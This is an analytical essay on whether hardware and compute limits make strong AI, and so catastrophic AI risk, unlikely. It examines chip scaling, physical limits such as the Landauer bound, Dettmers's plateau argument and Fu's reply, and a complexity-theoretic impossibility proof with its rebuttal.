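# Hardware limits and the case for catastrophic AI risk

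## What the hardware argument claims

The hardware argument is that the limits of computing hardware make strong AI unlikely, and that catastrophic AI risk therefore deserves little concern. Strong AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, whether or not it is conscious. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or the permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or through its own conduct. Everyone agrees that hardware has limits. The disputed claim, that these limits are low enough to prevent dangerous AI, is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

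The hardware argument predates today's AI systems. *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (Knapp, 2011) highlights the first point of an essay by the science fiction writer Charles Stross against the "singularity", the prospect of machines that improve themselves far beyond human ability. Stross argued that a singularity requires human-level AI, which he thought unlikely. In a forum thread about the essay, a commenter gave something close to the simplest form of the hardware argument. The commenter argued that human-level AI was unlikely because Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, would end in about 15 years (around 2026, counting from 2011), and general-purpose quantum computers were not coming soon. The commenter also gave reasons that would hold however much chips improved, chiefly that nobody yet understood how people think.

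Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the opposite case, for the coming of superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work), as numbered premises, so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. The sceptics' case goes into the same form:

1. Strong AI needs at least a certain amount of compute, the calculation available to train or run an AI system.
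2. Conventional hardware cannot supply that amount.
3. No alternative kind of hardware will arrive in time.
4. So strong AI is unlikely.
5. So catastrophic AI risk is small.

Every program needs some compute, so premise 1 is nearly trivial without a number. The argument depends on the gap between the compute that strong AI needs and the compute that hardware can supply, and the 2011 comment gave a figure for neither. Step 4 also follows only if premises 1, 2 and 3 are all true. Someone who gave each an independent 70 percent chance would give all three together about 34 percent. If one of them is false, strong AI might still be unlikely for some other reason. In 2010 Chalmers, who expected strong AI eventually, thought the biggest bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

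### What strong AI would need

Researchers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and the total compute a job uses in FLOP. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the finished model. Training uses an enormous amount of compute once, while inference uses a small amount each time the model is used, so premise 1 contains two thresholds, one for training and one for inference. A country might have enough compute to run a strong AI if someone gave it the parameters, but not enough to train one.

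The total for a training run is a product:

C = N × s × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, u the utilisation (the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves) and t the running time in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These inputs are round numbers, but the scale is realistic. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment.

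How much more compute strong AI would need is an empirical question, and people approach it in two ways. Some estimate how much calculation the human brain performs. Others extrapolate from what existing systems achieve with the compute they had, using scaling laws, which relate a system's performance to its compute. Commonly, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the compute. In the simplest version, performance is a + b log C, where C is the compute, so the factor is the same for every gain. For neural networks, researchers usually write the law as an error that shrinks in proportion to C^(−α). If α were 0.1, halving the error would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the compute.

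The same pattern appears outside neural networks. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a sceptical paper on self-improving AI cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. A sceptic can take this as a sign that the next few gains will soon become unaffordable, while an opponent can reply that more compute has kept improving performance. Neither reading settles premise 1, because no scaling law identifies the point on the curve at which a system counts as strong AI. Better methods also shift the curve by raising algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained from a fixed amount of compute, so any threshold stated in FLOP goes out of date.

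### What chips can supply

Moore's law bears directly on only one of the four factors in the product above: s, the speed of each chip. According to the Global Priorities Institute, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, or 25 doublings in 50 years. AI developers mostly use GPUs, chips that perform many calculations side by side. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* puts the doubling time of GPU speed at roughly two years as well, mainly because of smaller transistors and more cores (the units on a chip that calculate in parallel).

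Nothing in physics guarantees such a pace. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites an economic review reporting that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept to the schedule by putting far more people and money into research.

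A second trend, called Dennard scaling, gets less attention and has already ended. As engineers shrank transistors, they also lowered the supply voltage. A circuit's power grows with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage, so the lower voltage kept the power drawn by a square millimetre of chip about the same however many transistors it held. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, dates the breakdown of this trend to about 2004. Voltages stopped falling much, partly because the insulating layer inside a transistor was only a few atoms thick and let current leak through. Since then, the power each transistor draws has fallen more slowly than its size, so packing more transistors into the same area has produced more heat. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, and chipmakers turned to running several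 slower cores at once. The change hurt programs that must run one step at a time far more than it hurt AI, whose calculations split up easily.

The other constraint is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. If a workload performs I operations on each byte it fetches, and the bandwidth is B bytes per second, its speed cannot exceed I × B operations per second, whatever the chip's peak. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 3 × 10¹² bytes per second must do more than 300 operations per byte to reach that peak. Below that ratio, the chip is in a memory bottleneck, where it has to wait for data and faster arithmetic would not help. Markov observed in 2014 that chips already spent more energy on communication than on computation. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers makes memory movement central to his scepticism in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dan Fu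 replied to him on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) that a great deal of performance is still unused.

Evidence of this kind addresses only part of premise 2. The number of chips and how long they run matter as much as the speed of each chip, and they depend on money, electricity and factories. Proof that chips had stopped getting faster would not show how many of them people will build. Premise 3 requires evidence about how far laboratories have got with other kinds of machine, and whether those machines would speed up the calculations that AI uses. For quantum computers this is doubtful, since Markov saw promise in them only for niche applications. The premise also needs a date, because "in time" has no meaning without one.

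### The Landauer limit

The best-known physical limit on computing is the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit must cost at a given temperature:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Resetting an unknown bit to 0 reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. Rolf Landauer published the result in 1961, and experimenters confirmed it in 2012.

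Working chips operate well above this floor. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the energy of one switching operation at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, several thousand times the limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimates that the efficiency trend of the time would reach the limit in 15 to 60 years. The range is wide because the answer depends on how many bits a chip discards. The remaining gap is only a factor of about a thousand if every transistor on a 4.3-billion-transistor chip discards a bit, but the trend would take 59 years to close the gap if a 64-bit calculation discards just 64 bits.

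The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. It doesn't cap the total amount of computing, because more power allows more erasures. At the limit, a megawatt would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁶ erasures per second, and two megawatts for twice as many. Nor does it cap speed, which has a separate bound of 4E/h operations per second, where E is the available energy and h is Planck's constant, as *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* sets out. One joule would allow about 6 × 10³³ operations per second. Computing faster does take more energy, but mainly for machines that work through a problem step by step, and AI training already runs in parallel. According to *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (2021), a parallel computer can stay close to the Landauer limit even on large problems, while the energy a serial computer needs per operation grows without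 bound.

The limit does not apply to calculations that erase no information. Reversible computing avoids erasure by keeping enough information to reconstruct the inputs from the outputs, which takes extra memory or time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* finds no known classical lower bound on the energy reversible computing needs. Markov described the reversible circuits of 2014 as exotic and apparently unable to scale up, so at that point reversible computing avoided the limit only in principle.

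Landauer's limit does not rule out a machine with the computing power of a brain. Takahashi puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. The minimum energy Landauer's limit sets for a machine operation that erases a hundred bits is more than three thousand times smaller. The brain figure is rough, but the margin is wide. Takahashi concludes that an ordinary device with that much computing power is physically possible, but that going far beyond human performance on conventional digital machines would take a large amount of energy.

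Markov found more broadly that limits derived from first principles are mostly too loose to matter. Such calculations implied that Moore's law could continue for another 150 or even 600 years, while the industry's own roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20. The constraints that limit progress in practice are in manufacturing, heat and wiring. Engineers have a record of finding ways around these constraints, and the next one is hard to foresee.

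### Four readings of "unlikely"

Step 4 adds no new evidence, but it introduces the word "unlikely", which could refer to at least four conclusions of different strength: that strong AI is impossible, that it is unlikely this century, that it will be delayed by years or decades, or that it will arrive but improve itself slowly.

If strong AI were impossible, none of the dangers that depend on it would arise. For hardware to make it impossible, the available compute would have to stay permanently below what strong AI requires. Only physics could establish such a limit, not facts about this decade's chips, and the brain is an awkward counterexample. Chalmers thought it improbable that human processing is even close to the physical limits. Takahashi describes an "upper-bound scenario" in which machines' abilities stay below the human level, but he attributes the arguments for it mainly to doubts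 about versatility and autonomy, and very little to energy.

The claim that strong AI is unlikely this century is a claim about probability, and it reduces the danger only in proportion. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen writes the probability of a singularity as p(C) = p(C|B) p(B|A) p(A), where A is human-level AI within 100 years and B is an intermediate step. A hardware sceptic who lowers p(A) from 50 percent to 10 percent cuts p(C) to a fifth of its previous value. Whether the remaining risk deserves concern depends on the other two factors and on how bad the outcome would be.

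Most evidence about slowing chips most directly supports the claim that strong AI will arrive later. Suppose strong AI needed a thousand times more compute than is available now, which is about ten doublings. At one doubling every two years that takes 20 years, and at one every four years it takes 40. The slower pace leaves the eventual danger as large as before unless people use the extra time to make AI safer. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make this point against sceptics in their survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, because safety methods may take even longer to develop than the AI.

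Some sceptics concede that AI may reach about the human level and dispute only what is supposed to follow. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that they will then improve themselves very quickly. Doubling every two years would raise intelligence a thousandfold in twenty years, whereas in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom the same rise takes less than 18 months. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that growth will flatten at about our own level of knowledge, give or take a factor of ten, partly because of the end of Moore's law. If that is right, no single system will outrun everyone else within months, but disaster could still come in other ways. In Takahashi's "ecosystem scenario", improvement stalls before any one system can dominate, yet people come to depend on a network of AI agents that they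 can no more shut down than the power grid.

The move from step 4 to step 5 has a gap that none of these readings closes. With S for the arrival of strong AI, the probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe | S) × P(S) + P(catastrophe | not S) × P(not S)

Evidence about hardware mainly affects the estimate of P(S). If a sceptic lowers P(S) to 5 percent, the second term has a weight of 95 percent. Its size then depends on how much harm weaker systems can do with existing compute, either on their own or when people use them.

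## The case that chips have stopped improving

Premise 2 of the hardware argument is that conventional hardware cannot supply the compute strong AI needs. Tim Dettmers defended it in detail in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, posted on 10 December 2025 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). He knows the hardware well. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes himself as an expert in quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, and says that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs implement the findings of one of his papers. He left that field in August 2024, partly because he thought it was reaching diminishing returns. He dictated the essay and let an AI model produce more than 95 percent of the wording, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single phrase in it.

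### Dettmers's argument

The essay starts from the claim that computation is physical. To calculate anything useful, a chip has to bring information together from different places and combine it. Smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed to combine information, but Dettmers argues that the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, the fast memory on the chip. Its three levels use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are further from the circuits that calculate. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that an engineer could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ operations per second) on one chip, but that no memory could deliver data fast enough to keep up.

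He also concludes from this that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is already close to physically optimal, because it does local calculations and pools distant information in about the simplest way. He thinks human brains have reached a limit too, since a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to feed a larger one. The comparison with brains is weak support for a limit on machines, because the brain's limit comes from what one body can digest, whereas a data centre can draw on as many power stations as its owner can pay for.

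Dettmers then argues that, as a general rule, linear progress needs exponential resources, the same pattern as in the scaling laws described earlier. He gives two reasons. Physical resources interfere with each other as more of them are concentrated in one place, and ideas within a field overlap, so a new one mostly refines the old ones. He points to particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mainly ruled theories out.

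Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that every improvement since has come from features a designer can add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves data while the chip calculates, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Now that designers have added all of these, he expects only trade-offs, such as saving memory by calculating less efficiently. He accepts that memory, packaging costs and the way whole racks of chips work together could still improve, but thinks the rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

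Dettmers's forecast about AI progress combines the rule with the claim about chips. Suppose each year's equal step in performance takes k times as much compute as the last, while a dollar buys g times as much compute as it did the year before. Spending must grow by a factor of k/g each year. It stays level if g equals k, but if g falls to 1, it multiplies by k every year, which nobody can keep up for long. Dettmers thinks improvements in GPUs used to offset the exponential growth in required compute but no longer do. He concluded that one year of scaling remained, maybe two, which puts the end between December 2026 and December 2027.

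The historical part of this argument does not fit the numbers very well. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that compute for training leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. The periods differ, but together the estimates suggest that developers' spending (k/g) grew about 3.4-fold a year even while chips improved. Epoch also splits the growth in compute since 2018 into more chips (1.7 times a year), longer training runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). Together these give growth of about 3.6 times a year, or about 2.6 times without faster chips. If chips stopped getting faster, scaling would therefore slow a good deal but continue.

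Dettmers's argument is stronger for the period after spending stops growing. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, expects individual training systems to reach a cost of around $100 billion, after which they could grow little faster than chips improve, unless reliable AI agents arrive first. On this view, the pace of chip improvement matters most once spending levels off, but Dettmers says little in the essay about when that will happen.

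The title also makes a broader claim than the argument about chips could support. By AGI, Dettmers means a system that can do everything people can, including physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. His doubts about robots have little to do with GPUs. Data from the physical world is expensive to collect, specialised machines already do well in factories, and he thinks many of the remaining jobs, such as unloading a dishwasher, are hardly worth automating. All of that could be true even if strong AI existed, because strong AI needs only to match people at cognitive work. A system could outperform every lawyer, programmer and chemist at desk work and still not be AGI by Dettmers's definition.

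### Why chips wait for data

The memory bottleneck can leave most of a chip's computing power unused. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read every parameter the model uses and perform about two operations on each, a multiplication and an addition. A model that uses 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. The H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation of 2022, reads about 3.2 terabytes per second, according to Weights & Biases' *NVIDIA Blackwell GPU architecture*. It can therefore read the whole model about 46 times a second and write at most 46 tokens in that time. Writing 46 tokens a second takes 6.4 × 10¹² operations per second, about 0.3 percent of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ that the chip can perform on 8-bit numbers.

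The usual remedy is to serve many people at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everyone's next token, so serving a hundred users raises utilisation about a hundredfold. In this example, full utilisation would take a little over 300 users. This is harder in practice because the chip also has to store and read a separate record of each conversation, called the key-value cache. Dettmers calls moving these caches one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure. He also notes that large models run cheaply only for companies with many users, though he thinks better software could fix that. The bottleneck affects training less because the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process many tokens together.

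Memory has improved, however. The B200, a GPU from the Blackwell generation of 2024, has about 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth, which would raise the single user's 46 tokens to about 110. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would double that. At least for this one generation, the improvement is hard to reconcile with a shortage that gets steadily worse. It fits better with Dettmers's narrower point that GPU progress now depends on memory progress, a separate and slower industrial process.

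### Shorter numbers and bigger chips

Much of the recent gain in advertised speed comes from lowering precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so more of them fit on a chip, and memory can deliver more numbers per second. Neural networks still work well despite the rounding, especially if each block of numbers shares a scaling factor that spreads the 16 values over the range the block needs. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) describes the 4-bit and 6-bit formats that Blackwell's Tensor Cores support.

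This source of speed is finite. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. The investment firm BOND reproduces NVIDIA's figures for a data centre built from each generation of its GPUs, which show how much the sales figures depend on lower precision. The last two columns are calculated from the others by division.

| Generation | GPUs | Total speed (exaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | Speed per GPU (10¹² FLOP/s) | Speed per MW (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) |
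|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal, 2016 | 46,000 | 1 | 37 | 22 | 27 |
| Volta, 2018 | 43,000 | 5 | 34 | 116 | 147 |
| Ampere, 2020 | 28,000 | 17 | 25 | 607 | 680 |
| Hopper, 2022 | 16,000 | 63 | 19 | 3,940 | 3,320 |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 11,000 | 220 | 21 | 20,000 | 10,480 |

The table's speeds per GPU match NVIDIA's peak ratings for 16-bit arithmetic up to Ampere, 8-bit arithmetic on Hopper and 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the rating. In the table, speed per megawatt rises 3.2-fold from Hopper to Blackwell, but only about 1.6-fold after correcting for the shorter numbers. With the same correction, the gain from Ampere to Hopper is about 2.4-fold. The underlying efficiency was therefore still improving in 2024, but more slowly than before.

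Calculations that cannot use short numbers sped up far less. TechSpot's *Nvidia Blackwell GPUs offer massive power performance gains* reports about 45 trillion 64-bit operations per second for a Blackwell chip against 34 trillion for Hopper, a rise of roughly 30 percent. The small gain is partly a design choice. AI has no use for 64-bit arithmetic, so NVIDIA had little reason to devote much of the chip to it.

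Measured training speed falls between the two. On a benchmark that trains a model like GPT-3, NVIDIA reports that each Blackwell GPU was twice as fast as a Hopper GPU. But a B200 can draw 1,000 watts and an H100 only 700, so the gain in speed per watt is 1.4 times. Capgemini's *Innovation is moving at a great pace* puts the extra power at 70 percent, which would cut the gain to 1.2 times. It also repeats a claim by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that training a model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes 4 megawatts on Blackwell where it took 15 on Hopper, a gain of 3.75 times. Much larger models may benefit more from the new design, but the benchmark is the better guide to an ordinary workload. None of these figures account for price. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, a report from NVIDIA's annual conference, complains that the company's chart of tokens per megawatt leaves out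 what all the equipment costs.

A good part of the doubling came from using more silicon. NVIDIA says Blackwell Ultra, a later version, joins two dies, each as large as the printing equipment allows. It gives the chip's transistor count as 208 billion, 2.6 times as many as Hopper. Asterisk's article on Moore's law reports that transistor density is still rising while the price per transistor has stalled. If so, a chip with 2.6 times the transistors costs about 2.6 times as much to make, and performance per dollar improves only when designers get more out of each transistor, as they did with the features on Dettmers's list.

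It is much less certain that the list is complete. NVIDIA says Blackwell trains models about 12 times as fast as the A100, its Ampere chip, though the benchmark's organizers have not verified the A100 result. Most of that gain would count as one-off on Dettmers's account, but it arrived within about four years. Designers found the six features on the list in roughly a decade. Dettmers gives a good reason to think number formats are nearly exhausted, but no comparable reason to think nobody will find a seventh feature of another kind.

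### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, answered Dettmers within a week in an essay that Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu also leads the team at Together AI, a cloud company, that writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on GPUs. He grants that the physical constraints are real but thinks today's systems are nowhere near them. He argues that leading training runs use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed and that inference often uses less than 10 percent. He adds that hardly anyone has exploited training in 4-bit numbers, and that the models people were judging in late 2025 were trained on older chips.

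The 20 percent figure holds up, but it depends on measuring against the chip's 8-bit peak. Nesov quotes Meta's statement that it trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model at 390 trillion operations per second on each GPU, using 8-bit numbers. If those GPUs were H100s, which have an 8-bit peak near 2,000 trillion, Meta used just under 20 percent of their capacity. Measured against the H100's 16-bit peak, which is half as high, the figure would be 39 percent. Part of the apparent unused capacity therefore comes from NVIDIA rating the chip twice as high for numbers half as long.

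Even at face value, raising utilization from 20 percent to 100 percent is a fivefold gain that developers can make only once. No real run reaches 100 percent, because chips have to exchange results and wait for one another. Reaching 40 percent would be a considerable success and yield a factor of two. The full fivefold gain equals about 2.3 doublings, or just under five years of progress at the old pace of one doubling every two years. Developers have recently been increasing the compute in their training runs fivefold every year. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training might contribute another factor of two, for a theoretical total of ten.

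Most of the headroom in inference may be out of reach, although inference looks more promising at first because a system that uses 5 percent of its peak could in theory run twenty times faster. The example of the 70-billion-parameter model shows why. When memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed, better kernels can bring it closer to the bandwidth limit, but not near the limit set by arithmetic. To go further, engineers have to serve more users at once, use fewer bits per number or change the model.

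Designing the model, software and chip together could take the gains well beyond tenfold. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that such joint design matters more than faster chips, and that successive twofold gains can multiply to a hundredfold. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, shaped its model's specialised sub-networks to suit Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* covers related techniques for running a finished model. One uses different chips to read the prompt and write the answer, and another spreads the sub-networks across many chips. Both can considerably improve performance per dollar. Patel's hundredfold is a round number, not a measurement, but reaching it through chip speed alone would take nearly seven doublings.

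The way companies serve their models gives good support to Fu's remark about old chips. According to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, NVIDIA's older eight-chip servers hold between 0.6 and 1.4 terabytes of fast memory in one tightly linked system, while its newer 72-chip racks hold 14 or 20. A model too big for the older servers becomes slow and expensive to run, so companies that depended on them had to keep their models smaller. The new racks were still scarce when Nesov wrote. The unimpressive scaling results of 2025, which Dettmers took as a sign of the coming plateau, may therefore partly have reflected equipment that was on its way out. But this lag will end once the new racks are everywhere, so it gives no reason to expect faster progress after that.

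Fu and Dettmers are largely answering different questions. Dettmers asks whether the next chip will be much better than the current one, and he counts 4-bit arithmetic as a past gain because chips already have it. Fu asks how much more people can get out of existing chips, and counts 4-bit arithmetic as a gain still to come because few training runs use it. Both can be right, in which case the remaining gains are large but will run out, and whether they are enough to reach strong AI depends on how far away it is.

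Dettmers and Fu met on The MAD Podcast in January 2026. According to its summary, they agreed about usefulness, diffusion (how widely people use AI), and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps. Fu thought agents had crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, which he considered one of the hardest tests. Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind. They also discussed alternatives to the transformer that are already used in real systems, which is slightly at odds with Dettmers's claim that the transformer is close to optimal.

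### The forecast ten months later

By October 2026, the evidence was against the plainest reading of Dettmers's claim about cost. If performance per dollar had stopped rising in 2018, Epoch should have found almost no growth since 2023, but its figure is 49 percent a year, or a factor of about 3.3 over three years. A defender of Dettmers can answer that halving the length of numbers twice could produce a factor of four, so one-off features might account for all of the growth. A study by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, which Heffernan also reports, weakens that answer. It found that, with the number format held constant, the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic. But it measured speed per GPU rather than per dollar, and GPUs have become larger and more expensive and use more power.

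Performance per watt has improved more slowly. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of about 1.34 a year, doubling roughly every 2.4 years. Their result, published in April 2025, is evidence against a standstill since 2018, but it predates Dettmers's essay and doesn't cover the period after it. Most of the period covered by the dollar figure also came before the essay.

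A cleaner test would train and run the same model, in the same number format, on Blackwell and on Rubin, the NVIDIA generation that follows it. If Rubin needed about as much money and electricity as Blackwell, Dettmers would have been right about the chips, regardless of NVIDIA's peak ratings. A gain of 1.5 times or more on both measures would be hard to reconcile with his view that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* track the speed and cost of inference on real systems over time and could supply the inference half of the comparison. His forecast that scaling has one or two years left cannot be judged yet, because the earlier date is still two months away.

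AI models improved a great deal over the same ten months. That bears on his prediction of a plateau, but on its own it is very weak evidence about chips. A model can improve because its developer bought more GPUs, trained for longer, collected better data or found a better method, all with chips no faster than before. Dettmers's own work on coding agents produced large gains that had nothing to do with chips. He started with a small open model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Matching the model's slightly wrong function names to the right ones raised its score to 7 percent, and making sure that it closed its commands properly raised it to 14. Further changes of this kind brought it to 24 percent, about level with GPT-4o at the time.

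This example counts against the hardware argument, though not against the claim about GPUs. In the December essay, Dettmers observed that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai had reached the frontier without enormous resources, and warned the large laboratories that their hardware could become a liability. He goes further in *dlab Open Source Week* (2026), writing that agents have cut a year of research work to weeks or sometimes days, and denying that the future of research belongs to whoever has the most GPUs. The more this is true, the less a halt in chip progress would hold AI back.

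## The claim that no hardware could be enough

Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much more compute chips can supply. An argument from computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, would make their dispute irrelevant. If the compute needed to build strong AI grows exponentially, then the amount in premise 1 of the hardware argument is more than any realistic improvement in hardware could supply.

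Some tasks take 2ⁿ steps on an input of size n, such as trying every setting of n on-off switches. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps per second completes about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ steps in a day, enough for 66 switches. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only 76, because each extra switch doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Even the best quantum method for trying every setting would only about double the number of switches. If the task took n² steps instead, a thousandfold speed-up would allow inputs about 32 times larger. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in at most about n^c steps for a fixed c ("polynomial time"), and intractable otherwise.

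### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give the fullest academic version of the argument. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Situations and behaviours are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the maximum length of a situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The task, "AI-by-Learning", is to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that satisfies

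Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the score from blind guessing, and ε(n) is the margin above it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it is at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. If there were two possible behaviours and only one was human-like, guessing would score 50 percent. With n = 100 and d = 2, Dr. Ingenia would need 50.01 percent. The learning method can also fail most of the time, provided its chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

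The argument also generously assumes that Dr. Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, and that she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is certain to exist, and it may run quickly. The only difficulty is finding it, so the claimed barrier is to training and not to inference.

The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver receives samples that each pair an n-bit string x with a single bit y. The solver must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a huge family of problems that no one yet knows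 how to solve quickly.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. A solver could treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, run her method several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best one beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, almost certainly no perfect program exists. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

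Van Rooij and colleagues then apply the theorem to real AI. They argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must have a tractable way of finding it, which the theorem rules out. They conclude that because companies build their systems with tractable procedures, or cut short procedures that would take too long, the systems must fail in exponentially many situations. They call these systems "decoys" and consider it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. They also answer two likely objections. If today's systems seem human-like, they say, that is because people have not tested them rigorously enough. They also say engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because if making and joining the pieces were tractable, building the whole would be too.

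### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a gap in the proof where the solver feeds the puzzle's samples to Dr. Ingenia's method. The informal account defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the puzzle's samples, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof works if the method has to succeed on every such distribution, but then the task is to learn any pattern, not just human behaviour. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are too hard to learn.

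Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by content. None of the mathematics changes, so the proof would also show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. Yet Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012. The same substitution works for telling dark images from light ones by their average brightness. That task is certainly tractable, so a defender of the proof can't just say that the network somehow learned an intractable task.

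This objection defeats the proof as it stands, however good current AI is. It also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every distribution may make it much harder.

Van Rooij and colleagues come closest to answering this when they say that D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows plenty of data that no person would produce, such as strings that break every rule of grammar. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to his paper. Van Rooij and Guest cited the theorem again as a reason to regard AI systems as decoys in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article publicised by Radboud University.

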